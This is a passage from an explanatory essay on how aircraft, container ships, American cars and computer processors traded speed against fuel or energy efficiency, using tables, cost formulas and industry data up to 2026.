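The comparison has weaknesses in both directions. With the roomiest seating on offer, the 777 was more economical, using about 30 grams to the Lockheed's 36. But the method counts reserve fuel as burned, which is unfair to piston airliners because they often carried three hours' worth. US fleet-wide statistics support the main finding. Energy use per seat-kilometre fell by 43% between 1960 and 2000, but by only 23% when measured from 1955, when few jets were flying.

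Airlines accepted the first jets' high fuel consumption because they cruised 40 to 80% faster than the aircraft they replaced. Jet fuel was also much cheaper than the petrol that piston engines needed, so burning twice as much did not double the bill. Transport & Environment, the environmental group that commissioned the study, announced it under the title *Report Shows Fifty-Year Failure of Aviation Industry to Improve Fuel Efficiency*. The title omits the fact that passengers in 2005 travelled much faster than in 1955 on about the same amount of fuel.

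Engineers first made airliners faster by switching to jets, which burned much more fuel, and then spent decades bringing fuel use back down. Someone who tracked only fuel use from 1955 to 2005 would have missed the arrival of the jet.

### Pauses in the fuel record

Progress on fuel was uneven even within the jet age. Zheng and Rutherford report that, according to the ICCT's 2015 edition, average fuel burn fell by about 45% between 1968 and 2014, or 1.3% a year. The figures in the table below are from Hameed and Rutherford's 2025 update. Negative numbers are improvements.

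| Period | New types entering service | New types' share of deliveries | Yearly change, fuel per tonne-km | Yearly change, ICAO metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–74 | 9 | 34% | +1.8% | 0.0% |
| 1975–79 | 8 | 5% | −0.9% | −0.5% |
| 1980–84 | 14 | 22% | −3.4% | −3.1% |
| 1985–89 | 21 | 26% | −2.1% | −0.7% |
| 1990–94 | 21 | 20% | −1.3% | −0.8% |
| 1995–99 | 32 | 42% | −0.2% | −1.1% |
| 2000–04 | 24 | 14% | +0.2% | −0.7% |
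| 2005–09 | 26 | 15% | −1.5% | −0.3% |
| 2010–14 | 23 | 18% | −0.5% | −0.4% |
| 2015–19 | 17 | 33% | −3.5% | −1.4% |
| 2020–24 | 4 | 1% | +0.4% | −0.4% |

New airliners look less economical in the early 1970s mainly because the mix of aircraft that airlines bought changed. The economical new 747 made up almost 40% of deliveries in 1970, but its share then dropped to around 10% as sales shifted back to older and smaller aircraft.

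This doesn't explain why the ICAO metric barely moved in the 1970s, when oil prices soared. Peeters and colleagues say that fuel consumption became a major influence on design only in the 1980s. The Boeing 757 and 767 entered service early in that decade, and the fastest sustained improvement in the table followed. An airliner takes years to develop, so the 1973 rise in fuel prices could hardly have changed the average new aircraft before about 1980.

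The pause from 1995 to 2005 is harder to explain. Hameed and Rutherford attribute it to the continued production of older types, but they also counted more new types in the late 1990s than in any other period. New types were not always more economical. According to Zheng and Rutherford, nine that entered service in 1998 ranged from 16% better than ICAO's later standard to 10% worse.

Part of this pause also comes from measuring fuel burned per tonne-kilometre. Small regional jets, which burn a lot of fuel by that measure, grew from 4% of deliveries in the early 1990s to 29% in the early 2000s. They score better on ICAO's metric, which shows new aircraft still improving by about 1% a year.

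Fuel prices probably mattered as well. Zheng and Rutherford think a sharp rise around 2003 was a major reason progress resumed. That would fit the theory of induced innovation, but the only evidence is that progress resumed after prices rose.

The ICCT's explanation, that there are too few new types, fits the stagnation since 2020 much better, although the pandemic also changed which aircraft airlines bought. Only 1% of the jets delivered from 2020 to 2024 were of new types. Apart from the 777X, Boeing plans no new type before the mid-2030s, and Airbus doesn't plan to replace its A320neo family until after 2035. A new generation of airliner has typically burned about 15% less fuel than the one it replaced, but The Seattle Times estimated that developing one could cost more than $10 billion even in 2002.

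Engineers still have ways to save fuel. Hameed and Rutherford cite research that found the fuel efficiency of new aircraft could improve by up to 2.2% a year through 2034 if manufacturers adopted every cost-effective technology. In the few new types, manufacturers have used some of their design freedom for other goals. The Airbus A321XLR, for example, has a stronger structure and carries extra fuel to fly further. It beats ICAO's 2028 standard by 3%, compared with 8% for the average new aircraft of 2024.

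Designers sometimes give up fuel economy for other goals, too. Airbus kept the A380's wingspan to 80 metres so that the aircraft would fit at airports. Peeters and colleagues cite an estimate that it could have burned up to 11% less fuel with a wing of the best shape.

The record supports the claim that manufacturers chose economy over speed when deciding how to use certain new technologies, but not that effort shifted steadily from speed to fuel. With both the supercritical wing and the Sonic Cruiser, manufacturers could have had more speed, but they and their customers chose economy because speed near Mach 1 cost more than it was worth to them. Between such decisions, fuel use and speed sometimes both stayed flat for a decade. In 2000, no one could have determined from the flat speed trend alone whether airliners were becoming more economical.

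## Why ocean ships slowed down after reaching high speeds

Unlike airliners, which have roughly kept their 1960s cruising speed, ocean ships have become much slower, although shipyards could still build fast ones. The average container ship sailed at 14.7 knots in 2025, according to figures from the shipping association BIMCO in Cyprus Mail's *Suez Canal return could dent global container ship demand* (2025). The fastest ocean liner of 1952 ran at twice that speed in ordinary service.

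That liner was the SS United States. On its maiden voyage it crossed the Atlantic in 3 days, 10 hours and 40 minutes, at an average of 35.6 knots, and beat the Queen Mary's record by more than 10 hours. It had reached 38.3 knots in a trial a few weeks earlier. In regular service it ran at only 30 to 32 knots, which was enough for five-night crossings. The US government paid well over half of the ship's cost of about $70 million because it wanted a liner that could also carry some 14,000 soldiers quickly to a war without refuelling.

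Twenty years later, in 1972 and 1973, the American company SeaLand put into service eight very fast container ships, the SL-7 class, which could sail at 33 knots. Oil prices soared soon afterward, and high operating costs limited the ships' profits. The US Navy, which valued speed, acquired all eight in 1981 and 1982.

Container ships of the 2000s were slower than the SL-7s but still fast. The COSCO Guangzhou, from 2006, carried 9,500 containers and cruised at 24.5 knots. The smaller Maersk Boston, also from 2006, could cruise at 29 knots between China and the United States, but Maersk later left it and four sister ships idle in a Scottish loch.

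Shipping lines began slow steaming, or sailing well below their ships' top speed, around 2007, when fuel prices were climbing towards $700 a tonne. By 2010 nearly all of them did so. FreightWaves' *Alphaliner*, a report from the early years of slow steaming, describes the normal practice as 20 to 22 knots and "extra-slow" steaming as 17 to 19. Shipyards then designed new ships for lower speeds. Maersk's Triple-E class, which carries more than 18,000 containers, has a design cruising speed of 16 knots and a top speed of 23.

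| Ship | In service from | Usual or design speed | Fuel per day (estimate) | Fuel per nautical mile (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS United States | 1952 | 30–32 knots | 700 tonnes | 0.94 tonnes |
| SL-7 | 1972 | 33 knots | 640 tonnes | 0.81 tonnes |
| COSCO Guangzhou | 2006 | 24.5 knots | 200 tonnes | 0.34 tonnes |
| Triple-E | 2013 | 16 knots | 80 tonnes | 0.21 tonnes |

The fuel figures are rough. The 200 tonnes for the COSCO Guangzhou is a round number for a ship of its size. The others are estimates based on engine power, assuming 0.3 kg of fuel per kilowatt-hour for steam turbines and 0.17 kg for large modern diesels. Better engines therefore explain part of the drop in fuel use after the SL-7.

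### The cube law

Water resists a ship's hull with a force that grows roughly with the square of speed. Power is force multiplied by speed, so the power a ship needs and the fuel it burns in a day grow roughly with the cube of its speed. A faster ship spends less time on each mile, so its fuel use per mile grows roughly with the square of speed.

A ship that slows from 24 to 18 knots sails at three-quarters of its original speed. It burns 42% as much fuel per day (0.75³) and 56% as much per mile (0.75²). Each voyage takes a third longer, so a line needs a third more ships to move the same cargo, but the larger fleet still burns 44% less fuel. That calculation ignores time in port, which doesn't change with sailing speed. If ships spent 30% of their time in port before slowing down, the line needs only about 23% more of them.

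The cube law is an approximation. Fast ships also make larger waves, which can make the power they need rise more steeply than the cube of speed. At low speeds, the engine may run less efficiently, and onboard electricity takes a larger share of the fuel. Still, the law fits the SS United States well: its boilers ran at 54% of capacity in normal service, and the law predicts 53% for a ship that sails at 31 knots and can reach 38.3.

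By the estimates in the table, fuel use per container-mile fell by about two-thirds between the COSCO Guangzhou and the Triple-E. Slowing from 24.5 to 16 knots alone would have cut it by 57%, so most of the reduction came from lower speed and the rest from larger hulls and better design.

### The cheapest speed

A slower ship saves fuel but takes longer, and time also costs money. Let C be the cost of one day at sea for the ship and its cargo, in dollars, and P the price of a tonne of fuel. If the ship burns k × v³ tonnes a day at a speed of v knots, the cost of each mile is

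cost per mile = (C + P × k × v³) / (24 × v)

because the ship covers 24 × v miles in a day. Extra speed spreads C over more miles but raises the fuel bill for each one. The cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to v is zero:

−C / v² + 2 × P × k × v = 0

v = (C / (2 × P × k))^(1/3)

At this speed the daily fuel bill is half of C. The formula is a version of the equal-returns condition, since the last small increase in speed saves as much money in time as it adds in fuel. The cheapest speed is proportional to the cube root of C/P, so it responds weakly to either price. If the fuel price doubles, the cheapest speed falls by 21%.

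A ship that burns 100 tonnes of fuel a day at 20 knots, with fuel at $500 a tonne, has a fuel bill of $50,000 a day. If C is $100,000, 20 knots is the cheapest speed. If fuel rises to $1,000 a tonne, the cheapest speed drops to 15.9 knots, where the ship burns half as much fuel per day and the daily fuel bill is again $50,000. Each mile then costs $394. Staying at 20 knots would cost $417 a mile, less than 6% more.

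The value of C depends heavily on the market for ships. When ships are scarce, a ship that saves a day can use it to earn money on another voyage. When many ships lie idle, an extra day spent sailing slowly costs little beyond the crew's wages and other running costs.

### Passengers left, and cargo stayed

A chart of ship speeds since 1952 combines two changes, one of which is the loss of liner passengers to aircraft. These passengers wanted to save time, and aircraft were far faster than any ship could be. In 1957, aircraft carried more people across the Atlantic than ships did for the first time, and jets soon cut the trip to hours. Even at its trial speed, the SS United States would have needed more than three days. Because the power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, halving that time would have taken about eight times the power.

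The fastest ship began to lose money in 1960, and its owner withdrew it in 1969. It had never slowed down in regular service, but customers who wanted speed had switched to other transport. The military stopped sending personnel and their families on it in the early 1960s, partly because planners considered air transport the better option. Strikes, rising costs and lower government subsidies also contributed to the ship's decline.

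Most cargo had no such alternative, because air freight is too expensive for ordinary goods. Its owners stayed with ships but would not pay enough for fast ones. Suppose a ship carries 4,000 containers, each with goods worth $36,500, and the owners' money costs them 10% a year. A day's delay then costs $10 per container, or $40,000 for the ship. If that is 40% of C in the earlier example, the speed with the lowest combined cost to the shipping line and cargo owners is 20 knots. But if customers pay the same price for fast and slow delivery, the line will count only its own $60,000, and its cheapest speed is 16.9 knots. Ships can therefore sail more slowly than cargo owners would like, even when each owner refuses to pay more for speed.

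In 2010, some ships on the route between Asia and Europe sailed back to Asia at 14 to 16 knots, below the 18 knots typical of slow steaming. Ships usually carry less valuable cargo and many empty containers on that leg. The formula gives 15 knots instead of 18 if a day on the return leg is worth about 40% less.

### How closely real ships follow the formula

Over short periods, ship speeds change in the direction the formula predicts, but by much less. Blueconomy's *Unctad* (2026), a summary of the United Nations' yearly shipping review, reports that an index of the price of shipping containers from Shanghai was 37% lower on average in 2025 than in 2024. If C had fallen by as much and fuel had cost the same, ships should have slowed by 14%. The average speed in BIMCO's data fell from 14.8 to 14.7 knots, or less than 1%.

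The war that began with US and Israeli attacks on Iran on 28 February 2026 provides a test on fuel prices. ENGINE's *Costly bunker fuel puts brakes on boxship speeds* (2026) says that ship fuel in Singapore almost doubled in price between October 2025 and April 2026. The formula predicts that ships would slow by about a fifth. Alphaliner, a research firm that tracks container ships, found a drop of 2.3%, from 15.58 knots in the last quarter of 2025 to 15.22 in mid-April. (Its averages are higher than BIMCO's, so the two series can't be joined.)

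The doubling overstates how much more shipping lines paid for fuel over the year. The price of one common fuel rose from $515 to $1,450 a tonne in ten days and fell below $1,000 within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Shorter waits at Asia ports, including S'pore, as ships use 'slow steaming'* (2026). Port News' *Fuel prices up, ships slow down* (2026) gives a lower peak of $1,201. The German line Hapag-Lloyd paid an average of $635 a tonne in the first nine months of 2026, up from $535 a year earlier, according to Ship & Bunker's *Hapag-Lloyd's Bunker Consumption Down 3.8% in First Nine Months* (2026). A rise of that size should slow ships by about 6%.

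Timetables also make small adjustments difficult. Suppose a line uses eight ships to offer a weekly departure. Each round trip then takes 56 days, with 16 in port and 40 at sea. To slow down without skipping a week, the line has to add a ninth ship, which stretches the sea time to 47 days and lowers the speed by 15% in one step. Smaller speed cuts have to use slack in the schedule. Speeds fell most, by 3.6%, on the long routes from East Asia to South America and to Australia and New Zealand, and Alphaliner suggests this may be because schedules on those routes have more slack.

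The formula may fit better over several years, because lines have time to add ships and order different ones. Slowing from 24 to 18 knots is the cheapest choice if C/P falls by 58%. Expensive fuel and the glut of ships after the 2008 financial crisis could plausibly have caused a drop that large. Slow steaming kept spreading in 2009 and 2010, when fuel was cheaper than at its 2008 peak, which suggests that idle ships mattered at least as much as fuel. FreightWaves reports that 78% of services between Asia and Europe had adopted slow steaming, and that extra-slow steaming alone had absorbed capacity for 554,000 20-foot containers. But fuel prices and the number of idle ships both changed in those years, so the episode can't confirm the cube-root relationship.

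### Carbon rules, detours and spare ships

In January 2023 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, introduced two carbon rules for existing ships. One sets a technical efficiency standard, which many owners meet by limiting engine power. The other rates each ship's yearly emissions relative to its capacity and distance sailed. Slower sailing helps with both. Knowler (2023), writing for S&P Global, reports that container ships in April 2023 were 3.4% slower than in April 2019, but attributes this to a surplus of ships.

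The following year, container ships sped up with both rules still in force. BIMCO's average rose from 14.4 knots in 2023 to 14.8 in 2024, because attacks in the Red Sea had led most lines to send ships around Africa instead of through the Suez Canal. The longer routes tied up more ships. BIMCO's *Container Shipping Market Overview & Outlook* (2024) forecast that demand for ships would grow by 15.5% that year and supply by only 10.3%. Ships from Asia to northern Europe sailed 21.7% faster in the first three quarters of 2025 than in the same period of 2018, according to the Journal of Commerce (2026). Carbon rules may have kept ships slower than they would otherwise have been, but they didn't stop lines from speeding up when ships were scarce.

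The rules may have had more effect on other ships. In early 2025, bulk carriers averaged 10.7 knots, tankers for refined oil products 11.2 and gas carriers 14.6, all record lows, according to Clarksons Research figures reported by India Seatrade News. Some of these ships were also earning very little, which would have slowed them even without the rules.

Charging for carbon affects ship speed by raising the effective price of fuel. Hapag-Lloyd spent $170 million on emission certificates in the first nine months of 2026 and burned 3.6 million tonnes of fuel. The certificates therefore added about $47 a tonne, or 7%, to the price of fuel, enough to lower the speed at which a ship costs least to run by only about 2%.

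By late 2026 the detours were ending. MarineLink's *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound* (2026) reports that 36% of the container capacity using either route went through the canal in early October, up from an average of 8% between 2024 and mid-2026. BIMCO estimates that the detours had raised demand for container ships by about 10%. Shipping lines have ordered new ships equal to 42% of the existing fleet, according to The Maritime Executive's *Overcapacity Looms Over Container Shipping as Supply Pressure Mounts* (2026), and BIMCO expects the lines to slow their ships further in 2027.

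Container ships were already slowing in 2026, although the Shanghai price index more than doubled between January and August. By the formula, higher freight prices should have encouraged ships to speed up, at least partly offsetting the effect of more expensive fuel. Crowded ports may explain some of the difference, since a ship gains nothing by arriving sooner if it then has to wait in a queue. In August only 29% of container services kept to their schedules. ENGINE's *Slow-steaming needs port optimisation to deliver full emissions savings* (2026) reports an argument by the Global Maritime Forum, an industry body, that the full benefit of slower sailing may depend on ships and ports coordinating arrivals.

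If fuel prices ease, Alphaliner expects ship speeds to recover more slowly than they fell, based on what happened after the fuel price rise of 2022.

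## How American cars lost power and later regained it

Costs slowed ships down, and laws played only a small part. American cars lost power in the 1970s for several reasons at once, and new laws were among the most important.

In the 1960s, American carmakers competed on horsepower. A buyer in 1970 could order a Corvette rated at 390 horsepower, but by 1975 the most powerful Corvette had 205. Engineers still knew how to build the 1970 engines. Part of the drop came from a change in how manufacturers measured power, and the rest had several causes.

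### What ended the horsepower competition

In the late 1960s, insurers began to charge extra for cars with a lot of power for their weight, and young drivers paid the most. A surcharge lowers what a buyer will pay for more power, but it doesn't make an engine harder to improve.

The Clean Air Act of December 31, 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides a year later. The government later postponed these deadlines, but manufacturers had to start work at once. Some of their early changes, including firing the spark later and feeding some exhaust back into the cylinders, tended to reduce power.

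The exhaust catalysts that manufacturers planned to use also required a different fuel. Refiners added lead to gasoline to prevent knock, which happens when fuel explodes in the cylinder instead of burning smoothly. Lead ruins a catalyst, and without it an engine with high compression will knock. General Motors therefore lowered the compression of its 1971 engines so that they could run on low-lead gasoline. In an ideal engine, the share of the fuel's energy that becomes useful work is

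efficiency = 1 − 1 / r^0.4

where r is the compression ratio, the factor by which the piston squeezes the mixture before it burns. The standard Corvette engine went from a ratio of 10.25 to 8.5, which lowers the ideal efficiency from 60.6% to 57.5%. Real engines are much less efficient than this, but the formula suggests that they would lose about 5% of their power. Chevrolet cut the engine's rating by 10%, so other changes, or a less generous rating, presumably account for the rest.

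Safety rules made cars heavier and therefore slower, although they didn't reduce engine power. From the 1973 model year, for example, bumpers had to protect a car's lights and other safety equipment in a front impact at 5 mph.

The oil embargo that began in October 1973 made fuel expensive and sometimes hard to find. In January 1974, a national speed limit of 55 mph became law, which left drivers with fewer uses for a powerful engine. In December 1975, Congress passed a fuel-economy law to reduce dependence on imported oil. It required each manufacturer's cars to average 18 miles per gallon (mpg) in 1978 and 27.5 by 1985.

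General Motors lowered its engines' compression ratios about three years before the 1973 oil embargo, so expensive oil can't have started the decline. Expensive oil and the fuel-economy law probably helped prolong it by giving manufacturers a reason not to restore the lost power as soon as they could.

### How much of the loss was real

Until 1971, manufacturers advertised gross horsepower, which they measured on a test stand with an engine that didn't have to drive all its usual accessories or push its exhaust through the car's mufflers. Around 1972 they switched to net horsepower, which they measured with the engine equipped as it would be in the car, so the same engine got a lower rating.

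For 1971, General Motors published both gross and net horsepower. The standard 350-cubic-inch (5.7-litre) Corvette engine was rated at 270 gross and 210 net, so net was 78% of gross. The 1970 engine, which had higher compression, was rated at 300 gross, or about 233 net if the same percentage applied. By 1975 the rating was 165 net.

The engine's advertised power fell by 135 horsepower, or 45%, between 1970 and 1975. About half of that drop came from the change in rating method, and the real loss was about 68 horsepower, or 29%. This split applies only to this engine, because gross ratings were inconsistent and manufacturers probably understated some of them to avoid insurance surcharges.

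### The fleet since 1975

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected data on every new model of car and light truck since 1975. Light trucks include pickups, vans and most sport utility vehicles (SUVs). The averages in EPA (2026) start after the ratings changed and after much of the real loss of power had happened, so they show only the end of the decline.

| Model year | Power (hp) | Weight (lb) | 0 to 60 mph (seconds) | Fuel economy (mpg) | Power per 1,000 lb |
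|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 137 | 4,060 | – | 13.1 | 34 |
| 1980 | 104 | 3,228 | 15.6 | 19.2 | 32 |
| 1990 | 135 | 3,426 | 11.5 | 21.2 | 39 |
| 2005 | 209 | 4,059 | 9.0 | 19.9 | 51 |
| 2024 | 258 | 4,354 | 7.5 | 27.2 | 59 |
| 2025 (preliminary) | 264 | 4,441 | 7.3 | 28.1 | 59 |

Average power fell to a low of 102 horsepower in 1981. It was back to about the 1975 level by 1990, and by 2005 it was roughly double the 1981 low. The acceleration times are mostly calculated from power and weight, not measured.

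Average power fell by a quarter between 1975 and 1981, but weight fell by 21%, so the average vehicle lost little power relative to its weight. Manufacturers were building smaller vehicles with smaller engines, but the engines were still improving. The average gasoline engine shrank from 293 cubic inches in 1975 to 196 in 1980, while its power per cubic inch rose from 0.47 to 0.54 horsepower. That ratio has risen by about 0.02 a year for 50 years, a rate the EPA calls "remarkably steady".

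Fuel economy rose from 13.1 mpg in 1975 to 22.0 in 1987, then slipped to 19.3 by 2004 while power increased.

Some of that decline came from a change in what people bought. Light trucks grew from 25% of production in 1985 to 44% in 2005, and average fuel economy fell from 21.3 to 19.9 mpg. If buyers in 2005 had chosen the same mix of sedans, SUVs, vans and pickups as in 1985, the average would still have been 21.3, so the shift to trucks explains the whole decline over those 20 years, but not why fuel economy failed to rise.

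### How cleaner engines became more powerful

The catalysts on most 1975 models dealt with carbon monoxide and unburned fuel. A three-way catalyst also breaks down nitrogen oxides, but only if the engine gets almost exactly the right amount of air, about 14.7 kg for each kilogram of gasoline. With too much air, nitrogen oxides pass through, and with too little, carbon monoxide and unburned fuel do.

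A carburettor, which relies on the flow of air to draw in fuel, can't keep the mixture of fuel and air very steady. So engineers put an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and used a small computer to keep correcting the fuel supply. Volvo sold cars with this system in California from the 1977 model year, and it spread through the American market after a stricter limit on nitrogen oxides took effect in 1981. Electronic fuel injection, which sprays in a measured amount of fuel, suited the system much better than a carburettor. The share of new vehicles with carburettors fell from 90% in 1980 to 56% in 1985 and 2% in 1990. The EPA names stricter emission standards as an important reason.

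The same equipment helped engineers restore power. Fuel injection could supply each cylinder with the right mixture, and designers could shape the intake pipes for better airflow. The computer could set the best timing for each spark and delay it when a sensor detected knock, so engineers could raise compression again without leaded fuel. Because the catalyst cleaned the exhaust after it left the engine, they could also undo some of the early adjustments that had reduced power. In 1992 the standard Corvette again had a 350-cubic-inch engine with 300 horsepower and a compression ratio above 10. This time the 300 was a net figure, nearly 30% more than the 1970 engine's estimated 233, and the car ran on unleaded gasoline and had catalysts.

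Turbochargers, which use exhaust pressure to force more air into the engine, were originally a way to get more power. General Motors sold turbocharged cars in 1962, but they remained rare for decades. When fuel-economy standards began to rise in the early 2010s, manufacturers started replacing large engines with small turbocharged ones, which use less fuel in ordinary driving and can still match a larger engine's power when needed. The share of new vehicles with turbocharged gasoline engines grew from 2.6% in 2010 to 44% in 2024. Over the same years, the average gasoline engine became 15% smaller and 15% more powerful.

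New technologies for cars have typically taken 15 to 20 years to spread through the industry, so the average car of 1981 was a poor guide to what engineers already knew how to build.

### What fuel economy could have been

Engineers could have used all these advances to save fuel. To find out how much they could have saved, Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, collected data on nearly all the models on sale in the United States between 1980 and 2006, with more than 14,000 entries for cars and 12,000 for light trucks. He then estimated this equation, separately for cars and trucks:

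ln(mpg) = T + β₁ ln(weight) + β₂ ln(horsepower) + β₃ ln(torque) + other terms

Torque is the engine's turning force. The other terms account for manual gearboxes, diesel engines and differences between manufacturers. T is the year effect, a separate number for each model year.

The β values show how steep the trade-off frontier is. For cars, β₁ is −0.419, so a car that is 10% lighter gets about 4% more miles per gallon. A 10% cut in horsepower goes with a gain of about 2.6%, and torque has little effect. In light trucks, torque matters more than horsepower, probably because trucks need it for towing.

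The year effects measure how far the frontier moved. If a 1980 car and a 2006 car have the same weight, horsepower and torque, and don't differ in the other terms, those parts of the equation cancel out, and any remaining difference in fuel economy is the difference between the two year effects. That difference is 0.511 in this version of the equation, so the 2006 car goes e^0.511, or 1.67, times as far on a gallon. The lowest of Knittel's six main estimates for cars is 0.485, which he converts to a gain of 58%, although the exact figure is 62%. His lowest estimate for light trucks corresponds to 59%.

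Knittel concludes that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% between 1980 and 2006 if weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels. It actually rose by 15%. The EPA's averages show a smaller rise of 5%, from 19.2 to 20.1 mpg. These averages are estimates for real driving, while Knittel used laboratory results. The EPA's current methods would also give a car from the 1980s a somewhat lower figure than it has in the series.

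The equation also shows where the rest of the gain went. Among the cars on sale, average horsepower rose by 123%, torque by 46% and weight by 14%. With Knittel's β values, the extra horsepower used up about 41% of the 0.511, the extra weight 10% and the extra torque 3%. A third went into better fuel economy. The remainder reflects other changes, such as the near disappearance of diesel cars. Buyers' shift from cars to trucks then held down the average for the whole fleet.

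Manufacturers had reasons to use the gains this way. Gasoline became 30% cheaper after inflation between 1980 and 2004, and the fuel-economy standard for cars didn't rise after 1990. Both changes are documented independently of the stall in fuel economy, so the claim that effort moved to power isn't circular.

Progress in cars was also faster when fuel was expensive and standards were rising, averaging 3.5% a year in the early 1980s compared with 1.9% over the whole period. Newell and colleagues found no such clear effect for household appliances. The result for cars is based on only 26 yearly figures, and Knittel himself warns against drawing strong conclusions from it.

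### Objections to the estimate

The 60% might partly reflect higher spending. If manufacturers put more expensive technology into each car over the years, the year effects would include that spending as well as what they learned. Knittel had no data on costs, so he tested this with prices. When he added each model's price to the equation, the estimated gain for cars fell from 67% to between 62% and 65%. When he used only five manufacturers and allowed for the difference between their ordinary and luxury brands, the estimate was 58%. Spending therefore seems to explain little of the gain, unless it rose in ways that prices don't reflect.

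The equation also assumes that the trade-off between power and fuel economy was the same in 2006 as in 1980. Knittel relaxed this assumption by estimating the trade-offs from the first three years alone. This gave a gain for cars of 53% or 86%, depending on the form of the equation. He also compared each 2006 car with the four most similar models from 1980 and got 61%. The gain is large in every version, but the estimates vary too much to support a figure as precise as "nearly 60%".

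Knittel reports that earlier research by Lutsey and Sperling put the possible gain in fuel economy between 1987 and 2004 at 12%, while his own method gives about 22%. He thinks their use of yearly fleet averages and indirect measures of engine efficiency and drag biased their estimate downward.

The gain would be larger if the equation accounted for omitted factors such as cleaner exhaust. Cars in 2006 emitted much less pollution than those of 1980.

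A more basic limitation is that the finding concerns what manufacturers could have built, whether or not people would have bought it. Few buyers in 2006 may have wanted a car as slow as the average one on sale in 1980, which took 13 seconds to reach 60 mph. Knittel makes no claim about whether the country would have been better off with slower cars that used less fuel.

### Since 2004

Between 2004 and 2024, average fuel economy rose by 33%, power by about 17% and weight by 4%, excluding electric cars and plug-in hybrids. Applying Knittel's β values for cars to these averages gives a rough estimate that the frontier moved about 1.7% a year, close to the rate he found for 1980 to 2006. But more than four-fifths of the gain went into fuel economy, compared with about a third among the cars in his study. The calculation ignores torque and the continuing shift to trucks, so it probably understates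 progress somewhat. Still, it suggests that fuel economy recovered because manufacturers used technical progress differently, not because progress sped up.

Petrol prices and tighter standards pushed in that direction. Since 2025, the US government has removed much of the pressure that the standards created. Congress cut the fine for missing the fuel-economy standards to zero in July 2025, and the EPA abolished its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026. In September 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lowered the fuel-economy standards.

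The old standards would have required new vehicles to average 49.3 mpg in 2031. The new standards require 34.9 mpg, according to National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026). Both are laboratory figures, so they aren't comparable with the 27.2 mpg that the EPA estimates for real driving in 2024. AutoSpies' *It's Official* (2026) reports that the new rule took effect on 30 November, and that California and 25 other states, counties and cities have sued to overturn it.

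NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) claims that the earlier standards led manufacturers to make design decisions that didn't match what buyers wanted. If the old rules did redirect effort in this way, manufacturers should now put more of each year's progress into power and size, and fuel economy should flatten again. The government forecasts that Americans will burn 4.6% more gasoline through 2050 than under the old standards, according to AutoSpies, citing Reuters.

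The change may be hard to detect for some years. Manufacturers redesign a vehicle about every five years, so most designs on sale in 2027 will predate the new rule. High fuel prices also encourage efficiency. Gasoline cost close to $4.50 a gallon when NHTSA announced the rule, according to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026). The economist Sue Helper told NPR that weaker standards would slow progress itself, because American manufacturers would get less practice building efficient cars. The faster progress of the early 1980s partly supports her view, but fuel was expensive then too.

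Electric cars also complicate the averages because they are heavier and more powerful than comparable gasoline cars but count as far more economical. When their share of production fell from 10% to 7% in 2024, the average new vehicle lost 10 horsepower. Excluding electric cars and plug-in hybrids, average fuel economy has been roughly flat in recent years. Seven of the 14 largest manufacturers improved theirs between 2019 and 2024 only because of these vehicles.

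That recent plateau is not a physical limit either, since Toyota's average rose by 3.3 mpg in those five years. Most of the rise remains when plug-in vehicles are excluded. Toyota sold more full hybrids, which run partly on electricity they generate themselves. Across the industry, full hybrids averaged 35.5 mpg in 2024, compared with 24 to 27 for ordinary gasoline vehicles, but made up only 9.5% of production.

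The new rule will also move many vehicles from the light-truck category to the passenger-car category in 2030. The light-truck standard will drop by 14.4% that year. As with horsepower ratings in 1972, part of the drop will come from this change in what the figure covers.

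## How a physical limit turned chip makers from clock speed to energy efficiency

Horsepower in American cars eventually recovered, but processor clock speed never returned to its old rate of growth. Intel's 8088 ran at 5 MHz in 1979, and its fastest chip in 2004 ran at 3.8 GHz, as Gruener reported in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. Speed had increased more than 750 times in 25 years, or about 30% a year. Over the next 20 years, the top speed of Intel's desktop chips rose by only about 2.5% a year. A physical limit had already slowed the growth in clock speed when Intel moved engineers to other work in 2004.

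### What clock speed measures

A processor works in steps, and a clock signal sets the pace. Clock speed is the number of steps, or cycles, in a second, so a 3.8 GHz chip goes through 3.8 billion of them. How fast the chip runs a given program also depends on how much it does in each cycle:

speed = clock speed × instructions completed per cycle

A 2 GHz chip that completes 1.5 instructions per cycle is as fast as a 3 GHz chip that completes one. In early 2005 the hardware site AnandTech found that processors completed only 0.6 to 0.8 instructions per cycle when encoding video.

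Designers can raise the clock speed without better transistors by dividing the work on each instruction into more and shorter stages, like stations on an assembly line. This series of stages is called the pipeline. A processor constantly predicts which instructions will come next, and a wrong prediction wastes more time in a longer pipeline because the processor has to empty it and start again. The Pentium 4 had 20 stages in one version and 31 in the next, code-named Prescott, according to CPU Shack's *CPU of the Day* (2018). Intel planned 40 to 50 for the successor, Tejas, and hoped to reach 5 GHz with it and later 10 GHz.

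The public followed clock speed anyway. The computer industry had used it for years as a proxy for performance, London (2004) wrote in the Financial Times report *Intel cancels plans for faster Pentium chips*. The European Commission criticised government buyers for specifying only clock speed, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race*.

### How chips got faster without getting hotter

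A transistor uses energy when it switches, so the power that a chip uses for switching is

P = a × C × V² × f

where V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. C is the capacitance, the amount of electric charge that the transistors and wires take up per volt, and a depends on how many of the transistors switch in a typical cycle. Voltage matters most because it enters the equation squared.

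In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, the IBM engineers Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) set out rules for making transistors smaller. If engineers reduce every dimension and the voltage by 30%, each transistor takes up half the area, switches about 40% faster and uses half the power. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors without giving off more heat.

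The table applies these rules to a made-up chip of constant size. The last two columns show what happens if the transistors shrink but the voltage can't fall.

| | Old chip | Dennard's rules | Voltage stuck | Voltage and clock stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 100 million | 200 million | 200 million | 200 million |
| Voltage | 1.5 V | 1.05 V | 1.5 V | 1.5 V |
| Clock speed | 2 GHz | 2.8 GHz | 2.8 GHz | 2 GHz |
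| Power | 60 W | about 60 W | about 120 W | about 85 W |

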